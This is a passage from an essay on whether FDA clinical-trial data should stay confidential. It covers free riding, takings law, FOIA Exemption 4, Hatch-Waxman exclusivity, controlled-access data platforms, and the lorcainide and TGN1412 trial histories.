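The FDA could also simply overlook a repeat of a harmful trial. The court expected the agency to remember the hazards of Schering's drugs, but the agency had told Public Citizen that it kept no central file of trials stopped for safety reasons. Reviewers might still catch a repeat, because looking up one kind of liver damage is easier than listing every dangerous drug, and the FDA's databases have presumably improved since the 1990s. But the agency can miss a danger even in the file it is reviewing, as it did with the diabetes drug muraglitazar.

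The safeguard does not help patients who get a placebo in a duplicate trial of a drug that works, because the FDA has no hazard to act on. The FDA may even require the duplicate trial. *FDA Disclosure of Safety and Efficacy Data* (Fortunato, 1984) explains that a competitor seeking approval for the same drug through its own new drug application must compile its own safety and efficacy data.

### What the data cost and who would use them

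Trial data are expensive, and a company that pays for them gives up other research it could have funded. The Second Circuit's *Seife v. FDA* (2022) describes the effort behind eteplirsen, the muscular dystrophy drug whose files the journalist Charles Seife requested. Sarepta, the drug's maker, spent more than three years developing the procedures for two small trials, and the whole approval process took about nine years.

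Companies fear that competitors will use their results without sharing the cost. Suppose the maker of H-12 spends $40 million on each of four molecules, $160 million in all, and only the last one works. A rival that reads the files on the three failures can avoid those mistakes and perhaps develop a similar drug for $40 million. The rival can then charge less, because it has no failures to pay for. If every company expects this, each has a reason to wait for another to go first, and some drugs may never reach patients.

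Two forms of free riding are at issue. In the first, a generic company uses another firm's data to get a copy of the same drug approved. In *Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc. v. Harris* (1979), two leading manufacturers and their trade association asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to stop the FDA from approving generic drugs unless their makers had filed reports of clinical tests. In 1984 Congress gave sponsors a period of exclusivity instead. A speaker in the Engelberg Center's *Health Care at Reasonable Cost* argues that this exclusivity makes secrecy unnecessary for preventing this kind of free riding in the United States.

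In the second form, a competitor uses the data to develop a different drug. Schering worried about this with its asthma research, and the 1984 law gives much less protection against it. A patent on a successful molecule doesn't stop rivals from learning which earlier molecules failed, and a period of exclusivity doesn't help a company that abandons a drug, because it has no sales to protect. So the free-riding argument is strongest for failed drugs, which are also the ones the public knows least about.

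Sarepta's chief of staff, Ian Estepan, gave examples of how rivals might use the company's files on eteplirsen, a drug that makes cells skip over part of a faulty gene. They could design studies of drugs that work in the same way, plan trials against eteplirsen itself, or work out which outcomes Sarepta meant to measure next. Competitors do seem to be interested in files like these. Fortunato cites a 1977 FDA estimate that businesses made over 80% of the information requests it received.

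However, a company that has to publish its failures would gain something if its rivals had to do the same. The D.C. Circuit quoted an earlier decision that described the harm of disclosure as one-sided, because the company that submitted the information loses its secrets while its competitors go on "playing their cards close to their chest". This is a fair description of a single request under the Freedom of Information Act, but it fits a rule that applies to every company less well, because Schering could then have read about other companies' antifungals. A company that does far more research than its rivals might still lose on balance, and how much disclosure reduces investment has to be measured.

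Some claims to confidentiality have little to do with free riding. In 2001 the FDA approved Pfizer's painkiller valdecoxib (Bextra) for three uses but rejected it for acute pain, and posted its reviews of all four. Lurie and Zieve report that Pfizer complained, and that the agency took the reviews down and reposted them months later without the acute-pain material. Meanwhile, researchers sponsored by Pfizer published an article promoting the drug for acute pain, and sales rose by 60% in three months. After Public Citizen sued in 2004, the FDA released most of what it had removed. This material showed an increased risk of serious blood clots in patients who took the drug around heart bypass surgery. Doctors needed that information, and the free-riding argument gives no reason to keep it from them, whatever rivals might have learned from it.

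### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. If trial data are property, the government's publishing them might be a taking. Courts disagreed about this in the early 1980s, in cases about the pesticide safety data that companies submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Fortunato lists decisions by a federal appeals court that allowed the EPA to disclose such data, and a decision by a trial court in Missouri that found disclosure unconstitutional.

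The Supreme Court reviewed the Missouri decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It held that health and safety data can be property if state law protects them as trade secrets. Whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 a federal statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that guarantee, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies had notice under the law that the EPA could disclose their data. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not use the Fifth Amendment to block disclosure.

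The FDA could therefore change its rules for future trials at little constitutional risk, provided it warned companies first. Publishing its existing files would be riskier, because sponsors submitted many of them under regulations that promised confidentiality and could argue that the government owes them compensation. A court would then have to decide how much the results of an abandoned drug are worth. The amount might be close to zero for a molecule that nobody is developing any more, but substantial for something like Schering's asthma research.

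Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the FDA in 2023, claiming that the agency had passed confidential information about two of its drugs to companies developing generic versions. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) said that nobody had yet decided whether a drug company can bring a takings claim over such a disclosure. The court let part of the case proceed but worried that a Vanda victory might make it harder for the FDA to help other manufacturers, according to Citeline's *Trade Secrets In Court*. In January 2025 it entered final judgment for the government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* reports. Vanda lost because it had not developed the disputed specifications itself, according to BioSpace's *Vanda Loses Confidentiality Complaint Over FDA's Talks With Generics Developers*. The specifications concerned how the tablets dissolve, so the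 ruling gives little guidance on trial results.

### Patients' privacy and trials in progress

Privacy is a more serious problem in small trials than in large ones. Both of Sarepta's trials involved the same twelve patients, and the disease affects roughly 9,000 to 12,000 people in the United States, nearly all of them boys and young men. Only about 13% have mutations that eteplirsen can treat. A doctor or another family might recognise a boy from his age and the course of his illness. Study reports can describe individual patients, and removing every identifying detail may make a report on twelve people nearly useless. This is a good reason to control access in some cases, but it does not justify withholding group results or animal data.

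Disclosure might also damage a trial that is still running. The FDA had required Bristol-Myers Squibb to study how often its diabetes drug metformin (Glucophage) caused lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When Public Citizen requested the protocol, the company argued that patients would drop out, the results would become biased and competitors would raise alarmist safety concerns. Lurie and Zieve report that the court consulted two independent experts, who both thought disclosure would probably not harm the company at all. In 1997 the court ordered the FDA to release the protocol. The company's argument would be stronger for interim results, since patients who learned that one group was doing better might leave the other, but it cannot apply to trials that have ended.

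### Exemption 4 since 2019

Courts no longer ask whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, because the Supreme Court abandoned that test in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper, had asked the government how much each store received from the program, and a grocers' trade association joined the case to oppose the request. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports that the Court adopted the current test of private treatment plus an assurance of privacy, and refused to add limits that Congress had not written into Exemption 4. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the vote was 6–3, and the three justices who partly dissented wanted to keep some requirement of harm.

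On its own, this test would cover nearly every unpublished trial. But for requests made after June 2016, a separate statute also requires an agency to show either that it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects or that the law prohibits disclosure. In Seife's case, the FDA and Sarepta argued that the protected interest was confidentiality itself, so any disclosure would be harmful. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 2022 because it would have made the new requirement meaningless, and held that the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests.

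Sarepta still won. The court accepted Estepan's account of how rivals might use the data and did not require him to put a figure on the loss. One of Seife's experts had written that the study results had a "small incremental value to competitors", and the judges treated this as an admission that disclosure would cause harm. They also criticised Seife's evidence for hedging, which seems harsh, since people who request a document have usually not read it and can only estimate what a competitor would gain from it. The court added that the Freedom of Information Act has no exception for cases where disclosure might serve public health.

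The withheld material included study procedures, study results and "unrelated adverse events", according to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2020). An adverse event is an illness or injury during a trial. "Unrelated" normally means that somebody judged that the drug had not caused it, and outsiders would want to check that judgement.

Schering might still be unable to keep its blood-pressure file confidential under the current law, because a company has to describe the harm from disclosure in reasonably specific terms. But a company that can describe how a competitor would use its data no longer has to show that the damage would be substantial. The maker of H-12 could probably meet this standard with a short affidavit about a successor drug.

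The Second Circuit found that the FDA's own regulations gave Sarepta an assurance of privacy. The FDA could withdraw that assurance for future trials, and under *Monsanto* the sponsors of those trials would then have a weak claim to compensation. They could still argue that Exemption 4 applies, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether information can be confidential without an assurance. For files the FDA already holds, its past promises would continue to support companies' claims to confidentiality and compensation.

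## Exclusive rights and controlled access as alternatives to secrecy

Sponsors say they need secrecy because rivals could profit from trials they did not pay for. Two other arrangements address this worry without hiding the results from everyone. Under data exclusivity, anyone could read the results of H-12's trials, but for some years the FDA could not use them to approve another company's copy. Under controlled access, researchers can study the data if they sign a contract limiting how they use it.

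### Retesting drugs already known to work

Until 1962, a company had to show the FDA only that a new drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that the drug worked, and made no separate provision for copies. A generic company therefore had to submit its own evidence of safety and effectiveness even if its tablet was chemically identical to the original. The exceptions were antibiotics and drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, for which a company only had to show that its copy was equivalent to the original.

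The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984* (1984) reports that the FDA considered this retesting "unnecessary and wasteful" because the agency had already found the drug safe and effective. The committee added that the retesting was unethical because some sick patients would have to take placebos instead of a treatment known to work. For example, if 80% of patients heal on an ulcer drug and 30% heal on a placebo, a repeat trial with 200 patients in each group would leave about 100 people with ulcers that the drug would have healed.

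A generic company could sometimes avoid running new trials by filing a "paper" application, which cited published studies instead. But the FDA estimated that satisfactory reports did not exist for 85% of the drugs approved after 1962. These gaps in the literature helped protect the original manufacturers, and a company that published its trials in full risked helping a competitor.

Most generic companies seem to have stayed out of the market rather than repeat the trials. The committee counted about 150 drugs approved after 1962 that were off patent but had no generic version, including Dyazide, the most widely used diuretic for high blood pressure. It expected generics to save American consumers $920 million over 12 years. The committee's report is good evidence that the retesting rule kept cheap drugs off the market, but much weaker evidence that many patients took part in duplicate trials,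 because the committee did not count any.

### The 1984 bargain

Congress replaced the retesting rule with the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, known as the Hatch-Waxman Act. A generic company now has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that the body absorbs it at about the same rate and to the same extent. To test absorption, the company normally gives both versions to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. The FDA relies on the original company's trials for everything else. The Act also protects generic companies from patent suits until they apply for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hatch-Waxman Act* (2016).

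The original manufacturers received longer patents and a period of exclusivity. *Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (Rius Sanjuan, Love and Weissman, 2006) explains that generic companies cannot apply to copy a drug with a new active ingredient until five years after its approval, or four if they challenge a patent. A company gets three years of exclusivity for a new use of an old ingredient if it had to run new trials to get that use approved. PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, called the arrangement a "Grand Bargain" in a court brief.

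On an Engelberg Center panel in 2024, Rebecca Eisenberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, described exclusivity as something like a patent on trial data. Generic companies could not rely on the data for a fixed period, but could do so freely afterwards. Eisenberg presumes that Congress told the FDA to release the data because the original company's protection no longer depended on secrecy.

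### What section 355(l) opens

Under 21 USC 355(l), the FDA must release the safety and effectiveness data in a new drug application (NDA) on request, "unless extraordinary circumstances are shown", once any of five conditions is met. Four concern applications that sponsors have abandoned or the FDA has finally rejected, approvals it has withdrawn, and products it decides are not new drugs. The fifth, which matters most for drugs on the market, is met when the first generic version is approved, or when one could have been approved.

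If the FDA approved H-12 in January 2027 and nobody held a patent, the file would open in January 2032 at the earliest. A patent could delay that by many years. Merck sold rofecoxib for about five years, so under the clause its files would have opened too late to warn most of the people who took it.

The FDA has hardly used the clause. Richard Kingham, a lawyer who has defended manufacturers in disclosure disputes since the 1970s, told the Engelberg Center panel that he knew of no case in which the agency had released all the data on a drug. The agency usually asks the manufacturer and the requester to agree on a few documents. Kingham's explanation is that competitors wanted the data mainly to get their own products approved, and they no longer need them by the time the clause applies. That explains competitors' lack of interest, but doctors and researchers have other reasons to request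 the data.

Eisenberg complained that the FDA reads "extraordinary circumstances" as if it meant ordinary ones. The history mostly supports her. Congress took the clause almost word for word from a 1974 FDA regulation, and the agency said then that such circumstances would be rare. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote that the terms should keep the meaning they had in the regulation. But Eisenberg acknowledged that the Act's sponsors endorsed the FDA's narrower reading in last-minute additions to the legislative record.

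The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that the clause would not cover investigational new drug applications (INDs), however generously the FDA read it. The committee wrote in its report that it did not intend to change the rules on the confidentiality of INDs, which supports that holding.

### How exclusivity can cause a duplicate trial

Suppose the FDA approves the drug H-12 in January 2027 and posts every study report on its website the same day. No patents cover the drug. A generic company that reads the reports, is convinced the drug works and wants to sell a copy has three choices.

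The company making the copy can wait until January 2032 to apply. If the FDA then takes 18 months to approve the copy, the average that Rius Sanjuan and colleagues gave in 2006, it goes on sale in mid-2033. Nobody repeats a trial, but patients pay the original price for six and a half years.

The generic company can pay H-12's maker for a right of reference, which is permission to rely on the data. The maker can refuse and probably will, because competition usually lowers the total profit that companies make from a drug, so the generic company can't earn enough from its copy to compensate the maker for its lost profit.

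The company can instead repeat the trials, because exclusivity doesn't prevent the FDA from approving an application based on the company's own evidence. If the trials cost $40 million and take four years, and the FDA needs another year, the copy goes on sale in January 2032. Several hundred people with hay fever will have taken a placebo to establish a result that was already available online.

Longer exclusivity makes duplicate trials more likely. Most companies would presumably wait rather than spend $40 million on a repeat trial for an 18-month head start. But if exclusivity lasted ten years, the head start would be six and a half years, and a repeat trial might be a good investment for a best-selling drug.

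Publishing the results does not solve this problem, because the generic company already knows them but the FDA is not allowed to accept them from that company. The five-year bar also covers applications that rely on other people's published studies. Europe had a similar restriction when Rius Sanjuan and colleagues were writing. A company could cite the literature in place of trials only after the drug had been in established medical use for ten years.

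Rius Sanjuan and colleagues object that repeating human trials of a drug already shown to work is generally unethical. A company that agrees with them and can't get permission has to wait, so they regard exclusivity as just a way to delay generic drugs. The industry answers that somebody has to pay for the first trials. Kingham told the Engelberg Center panel that companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on these data, and that designing and running the trials is their main contribution to medicine. Defenders of the 1984 Act can also point out that before it, the duty to repeat the trials of newer drugs had no end date.

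The industry's answer is a reason to delay competitors, but not to let them in early if they repeat the trials. A flat five-year ban on copies would protect H-12's maker at least as well, and nobody would have a reason to run a duplicate trial. American law comes close to this for rare-disease drugs. For seven years, the FDA generally may not approve the same drug for the same disease, no matter who ran the trials. However, a flat ban would also shut out a company that had developed the same drug independently.

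#### Sharing the cost

Rius Sanjuan and colleagues would instead let the generic company rely on the data immediately if it paid a reasonable share of the cost of producing them. The United States has such a system for pesticides.

The difficulty is deciding which costs count. Suppose again that H-12 cost its maker $40 million, after $120 million on three molecules that failed. If the generic company expects a quarter of the sales and pays a quarter of the cost of H-12's trials, it owes $10 million, and the maker bears the whole cost of the failures. If the failures count too, the generic company owes $40 million. That is as much as a repeat trial would cost, but the company could start selling years earlier and nobody would have to take a placebo. Counting the failures seems better, because companies also need to recover those costs. However, a regulator would then have to audit spending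 on abandoned projects, which companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### What the trade treaty requires

Under Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, member governments must protect some trial data against "unfair commercial use". The article covers undisclosed data that took considerable effort to produce and that a government requires before it will approve a product containing a new chemical. Governments must also protect these data against disclosure, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

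The treaty does not define unfair commercial use. Rius Sanjuan and colleagues argue that it does not require exclusivity, and that a country can comply just by preventing disclosure and misappropriation. Its regulator could then use the original company's secret file to approve a generic immediately. This would help patients who need cheap drugs and make repeat trials unnecessary, but it depends on the file staying secret. People who want generics quickly and people who want open data may therefore disagree about the best way to comply. A government that grants exclusivity has a good argument that it may publish the data, because it has taken steps against unfair use. The FDA grants exclusivity but still withholds the data in most cases.

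Kingham objects to publication mainly because of its effects in other countries. He told the Engelberg Center panel that American exclusivity does not depend on secrecy, but that in Australia, China and many other places a company loses its exclusivity if its data become public. A rival could also download an American file and submit it to a foreign regulator. He recalled a dispute in which a competitor asked the FDA for the complete application for a biological drug. The manufacturer submitted statements from European experts that the competitor could use the file to win approval in Europe, and the FDA was prepared to treat this as an extraordinary circumstance. The companies settled when the competitor turned out to need only a few items.

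This is a serious objection to releasing complete files on the day of approval, but a weaker one to releasing study reports. By Kingham's own account, European regulators had released such reports for years, and he knew of no company that had used them to win approval elsewhere. He doubted that a competent regulator would accept a report from a company that lacked the underlying patient records.

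### How researchers get controlled access

Controlled access is meant to let outsiders check patient records without giving the records to rivals. It relies mainly on a data use agreement, a contract between the researcher's institution and the data holder that sets out who may see the data, for what purpose and for how long.

Joseph Ross, who led the rofecoxib analysis, founded the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project in 2013 with his colleague Harlan Krumholz. It now offers data from more than 500 trials, and its current partners are Johnson & Johnson and the consumer health company Kenvue. The Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* explains how the project decides on requests. The lead researcher must belong to an institution such as a university, hospital or government agency, and must name the trials and the research question. YODA's staff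 check that the project has a clear scientific purpose, would add to general medical knowledge and needs more than summary data. They send difficult cases to outside experts. The partner company says whether anyone is already doing similar research, but similarity is not a reason to refuse a request. YODA posts the proposal and its decision online.

Under the agreement, researchers normally work on a secure server from which they cannot copy the patient records. Access lasts a year and can be renewed. When the project ends, they must destroy any local copies and prove it within 30 days. They can look at the data for another five years to answer questions about their article, but need new approval for any new analysis.

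YODA rejects projects that have a commercial purpose or are meant to support litigation. The lawyers whose cases revealed the rofecoxib data could not have obtained the data under those rules.

Proposals submitted to ClinicalStudyDataRequest, which serves several large drug companies, go through a preliminary check and then a review by an independent panel. The site's *Metrics* page gives the number of proposals that passed each stage between May 2013 and spring 2024.

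| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 757 |
| Met the basic requirements | 593 |
| Approved by the panel | 484 |
| Agreement signed | 384 |
| Data ready for use | 374 |
| Results published | 129 |

The panel rejected 91 proposals or told the researchers to resubmit. More researchers than that, 134, withdrew or stopped replying during the preliminary check.

These numbers make the companies look more open than they are, because researchers can apply only for trials that a company has agreed to list. By September 2022, researchers had asked about 1,791 unlisted trials, and the companies had refused access to 1,034 (58%). GSK agreed to requests for 216 of 303 trials, and Eisai to requests for 6 of 67. A difference that large suggests access depends a good deal on which company ran the trial, though some refusals may have had good reasons, such as the difficulty of concealing patients'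 identities in a small trial.

Vivli, a larger platform, listed 8,711 studies on 1 October 2026. It had received 2,233 requests, of which 1,054 had led to an approval, 281 had led to a denial, and 865 had been withdrawn by the researchers. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* includes a request to use data from three Pfizer trials to predict how children and adolescents with depression respond to antidepressants. The request fell outside Pfizer's data-sharing policy. The paroxetine trial gave outsiders good reason to want data on this subject.

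Researchers rarely used the platforms to check sponsors' claims, at least in the early years. Ann Marie Navar of Duke University studied three platforms and found that few requests were meant to validate published results, according to Citeline's *Open Trial Databases Not Widely Popular*. Validation had been one of the main reasons for demanding the data, but most researchers used it to study new questions. That work is still valuable, and YODA's home page counts 215 publications from 166 projects, but research of this kind would not have revealed rofecoxib's harms early.

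### A competitor planning a trial

A second company might design a nausea drug that resembles H-12 and want to know whether H-12 affected the heart. It couldn't get the answer from YODA, because the company's purpose is commercial. By 2024, ClinicalStudyDataRequest had turned away only two proposals over a conflict of interest or a competitive risk, but companies that expect a refusal have little reason to apply.

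The company could still benefit indirectly if a university pharmacologist obtained the H-12 data, compared them with data on related drugs and published a warning. But the pharmacologist would already have to suspect a problem, because applicants must name the trials they want and can't browse the records. H-12's maker would also have to agree to share a trial of a drug it had given up. Even then, the warning might come too late. In the four proposals from 2021 with timing on the *Metrics* page, researchers waited an average of five and a half months for the data before they could start any analysis.

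So controlled access does much more for a doctor who doubts the published results of a drug already on sale than for the volunteers in the second company's trial. The rule that protects H-12's maker from competitors also keeps the warning from researchers about to test a similar molecule.

Eisenberg suggested a possible way around this to the Engelberg Center panel. The FDA already runs Sentinel, a system that answers safety questions by searching insurance and medical records without publishing them. The agency could search the trial data in its own files in a similar way, so that researchers could avoid exposing new patients to risks that someone had already studied. If the system were open to companies and covered INDs, the maker of the nausea drug could ask whether molecules with a certain structure had disturbed the heart's rhythm, and get a yes or no without seeing anyone's file.

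Even a short answer could reveal something valuable, as with Schering's asthma drug, whose unexpected effects were the clue to how it worked. The FDA would have to accept only questions about serious harms and watch for companies that asked a long series of them. Eisenberg thought such a system might need new legislation and money. Kingham said that access for legitimate research might work if nobody could misuse the data.

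## Whether secrecy causes harmful trials to be repeated

A warning system like the one Eisenberg suggested would protect volunteers only if companies now injure people because they can't see each other's results. Critics of secrecy often cite lorcainide, a heart drug that British doctors tested in 1980, and TGN1412, an antibody that nearly killed six men in London in 2006. In both cases somebody had an unpublished result that looked like a warning and other people later came to harm, but that sequence alone doesn't show that publication would have protected them.

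To blame secrecy for a harmful trial, one has to show four things:

1. An earlier trial had already produced the relevant result.
2. The people who planned the later trial could not see it.
3. They would have cancelled or changed their trial if they had seen it.
4. The trial harmed participants in a way that this change would have prevented.

Suppose the maker of the nausea drug tests it on 40 volunteers and three develop dangerous heart rhythms. H-12's file, which the company could not read, had shown the same problem years earlier. If the company had read it, it might have dropped the drug or started with a much lower dose, but it might also have decided that its molecule was different enough to run the trial unchanged. The best guide to how researchers would have reacted to evidence they never saw is usually how they treated the evidence they did have.

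### Lorcainide

After a heart attack, many patients have irregular heartbeats, called arrhythmias, which often come before an early death. By the 1970s doctors had drugs that suppressed arrhythmias. John Hampton, a Nottingham cardiologist and the senior author of the lorcainide trial, recalls in *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015) that it seemed obvious that such drugs would save lives. His article, written for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of testing treatments, describes the trial in detail.

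Hampton's team randomly gave patients lorcainide or a placebo within an hour of admission to hospital, and continued treatment for six weeks. They wanted about 100 patients, which they thought would be enough to show a 25% fall in serious arrhythmias but not an effect on survival. Nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. *Reporting bias in medical research* puts the lorcainide group at 49, but *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, which reanalyses the article the team eventually published, gives 48, as Hampton does.

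Lorcainide did suppress arrhythmias. In the sixth week, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe ones, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But the team could measure only the 58 of the original 95 patients who were alive and still in the trial, so this favorable comparison left out anyone the drug might have killed by then.

#### How strong the warning was

Ten people died in the trial. If lorcainide had no effect on survival, each of them was about equally likely to have been in either group, and the chance that nine or more would have been on lorcainide is about 0.8%. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction raises the chance to about 1.5%. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives 1%. All three figures are well below the usual 5% threshold.

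The size of the effect was much less certain. The death rate on lorcainide was nearly nine times the rate on placebo, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 1.2 to 67 times. The result was also fragile. If one of the nine deaths on lorcainide had been in the placebo group instead, the probability of so uneven a split by chance would have risen from 1.5% to about 9%.

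Hampton's team thought the deaths were probably due to chance. About 10% of all the patients had died, as the team had expected, and the deaths on lorcainide had no common pattern. The team also hadn't planned to compare death rates, and by convention an unplanned finding is only a hypothesis to test in another trial. This convention sensibly protects against false alarms, especially in a trial like this one, which also compared the groups on 48 measurements of heart rhythm. But Hampton's team didn't run another trial. They were following the rules of the time, and Hampton later suspected that those rules had kept them from seeing the drug's harms.

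#### Why nobody could read it

The team sent their article to *The Lancet* and then to two or three cardiology journals, all of which rejected it immediately. The drug's maker abandoned lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and cardiologists became more interested in drugs that dissolve blood clots. In 1993 someone remembered the trial during a coffee break. The leading journals rejected the article again, and the *International Journal of Cardiology* accepted it after the team added "publication bias" to the title.

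Other researchers therefore could not see the result for 13 years, although nobody was keeping it secret. Hampton would presumably have sent it to anyone who asked, but no public registry listed the trial, so they didn't know to ask. A registry or a more interested editor would have helped, but a law against confidential trial data would have made no difference.

#### The trial that followed

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three drugs, including encainide and flecainide, which belong to the same subclass as lorcainide. The investigators first gave the drugs to patients who had survived a heart attack, and kept only those whose arrhythmia a drug suppressed. By the end of March 1989, they had kept 1,727 of the 2,309 people recruited. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already appeared to work for everyone who took one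 in the main part of the trial.

According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count of deaths as 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

That is a death rate of 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. At the placebo rate, about 26 of the 755 patients on the drugs would have died. The drugs therefore killed about 37 people in the trial, or roughly one in 20 of those who took them.

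Publishing Hampton's result might not have prevented those 37 deaths, because CAST was not a duplicate of his trial. His study of 95 people, with ten deaths, could not settle whether the two other drugs tested in CAST were dangerous to patients further along in their recovery. A cardiologist who believed in encainide could have read about lorcainide and attributed the deaths to chance, as Hampton himself had. Sensible Medicine, a newsletter by doctors, gives the same reason for doubting that earlier publication would have ended the profession's faith in these drugs.

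The best response to the lorcainide deaths would have been a large trial much like CAST several years sooner, and it might have killed about as many participants. The patients who stood to gain from early publication were those outside the trials, whose doctors would have stopped prescribing the drugs earlier.

#### Warnings already in print

Even without the lorcainide results, doctors had access to published evidence against these drugs. Researchers first reviewed the trials systematically in 1983, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, and critics were already questioning in print whether the drugs did any good. In 1988, a review of 14 trials found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug than on placebo, though the confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. The next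 year, a review of eight hospital trials found a statistically significant increase in deaths.

Iain Chalmers, who had called underreporting misconduct in 1990, had often used lorcainide to show why every trial should be published. He asked Hampton for the full story and drew attention to those reviews in *The true lorcainide story* (2015). The reviews showed that the drugs were probably lethal, yet doctors kept prescribing and researchers kept testing them. People who disregarded a review of 14 trials might well have disregarded one small trial from Nottingham too.

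Chalmers's point applies more strongly to doctors than to the CAST investigators. By March 1989 the average patient had been in CAST for ten months, so the reviews of 1988 and 1989 came too late to prevent the trial. The doubts raised in 1983 came early enough, but they were about the lack of a benefit, and a lack of proven benefit is a reason to run a trial.

Hampton believes his result would have strengthened the reviews, and a rough calculation supports this. Adding his 95 patients to the 14 trials in the 1988 review, with results weighted by their precision, raises the estimated increase in the odds of death from about a third to about a half, and the confidence interval then excludes no effect. However, those 14 trials followed patients for no more than two days and tested lidocaine, an older drug that works somewhat differently, so a statistician could reasonably refuse to pool them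 with a six-week trial of lorcainide. The 1989 review reached significance without Hampton's patients, so by this calculation, publishing his trial would have brought the statistical case against the drugs forward by about a year.

#### Deaths outside the trials

Thomas Moore claimed in his book *Deadly Medicine* that these drugs had killed more Americans than combat in the Korean or Vietnam War. If he was right, even a year's warning would have saved many people.

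*Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) tested the claim by comparing sales of the drugs with deaths from coronary artery disease in the United States between 1982 and 1991. The death rate fell steadily throughout. If the new drugs had killed people on the scale Moore described, the rate should have risen above its trend as sales grew and dropped back after CAST, when sales of encainide and flecainide fell by 75%.

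The death rate showed no such bump. It was 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, before flecainide went on sale, and 103 in 1990, after CAST. If it had fallen steadily between those years, it would have been about 117 in 1987 and 112 in 1988, when sales peaked. The actual rates were 114 and 110. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the figures easily ruled out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

The study's method could not have detected a few hundred extra deaths a year. A more serious problem is that encainide and flecainide largely replaced older drugs for arrhythmia, and total sales of the class fell slightly in the two years before CAST. If the older drugs were just as dangerous, switching patients to the new ones would not have changed the national death rate, and all the deaths the drugs caused would already be part of the trend line. So the study is good evidence that the two new drugs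 did not cause a sudden, large rise in deaths, but it can't show that the class as a whole was safe.

Hampton's claim is broader than Moore's, which concerns two drugs. He writes that researchers could have helped to avoid tens of thousands of early deaths by combining the results of earlier trials of anti-arrhythmic drugs as they came in. Anderson and colleagues did not refute this. But most of those results were in journals, where anyone could have combined them, so secrecy did not cause those deaths either.

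### TGN1412

In March 2006 eight healthy volunteers took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The company TeGenero had designed this antibody to treat autoimmune and immune-deficiency diseases. It switched on T cells, white blood cells that help direct the immune system, by attaching to CD28, a receptor on their surface. *Learning from the TGN1412 trial* (Goodyear, 2006) reports that the two volunteers on placebo were unharmed. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) describes multiple organ failure in all six men who received the antibody. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

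An earlier, unpublished trial of a similar antibody had produced a similar reaction. Decullier, Chan and Chapuis (2009), in *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials*, write that the men might have escaped harm if its results had been known. The British doctor Ben Goldacre writes in *Bad Pharma* (2012) that in this trial, about ten years before, a researcher gave one person an antibody that attached to CD28 and two other receptors, and that person became ill. Goldacre blames an academic culture in which researchers thought it normal to leave results unpublished. As with lorcainide, TeGenero could not have read the result, though apparently no rival company was guarding it.

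One sick person is weaker statistical evidence than Hampton's ten deaths, but it would have been more likely to change a decision. Cardiologists thought that anti-arrhythmic drugs saved lives, so they needed strong evidence to give them up. TeGenero's volunteers were healthy and could not benefit medically from the antibody. The company could have responded to a weak warning by lowering the dose or waiting a day between volunteers, and either precaution would have been easy to take.

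#### What TeGenero could have known anyway

Some warnings were available even without the unpublished experiment. Bioethics Today's *The Disasterous Clinical Trial in London* quotes a report in *The Times* that American trials of a similar antibody had caused severe toxic reactions in patients the year before. The immunologist Angus Dalgleish told the newspaper he was amazed that the London trial had gone ahead. According to the report, the British regulator had not consulted outside specialists, who would have advised against the trial.

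Dutch researchers later applied a list of risk factors to the data that were public before the trial. They concluded that nobody should have given TGN1412 to healthy people without more laboratory work, according to Zenopa's *Key data 'missing' in botched drugs trial* (2006). However, they already knew how the trial had ended, which makes warning signs much easier to recognise.

The British health secretary appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. It found that TeGenero's laboratory and animal studies had met the regulator's requirements but had not predicted a safe dose for humans. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that a team of 20 British government scientists needed six months to reproduce the reaction in human cells. Regulators could then require other companies to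 run the same test.

The group also recommended in its interim report that researchers give the first dose of a new drug to one person and wait long enough to see any reaction. In London, all six men received the antibody on the same morning. If the doctors had waited, they would probably have injured one man instead of six, whether or not they knew about the earlier experiment.

#### What the expert group said about sharing

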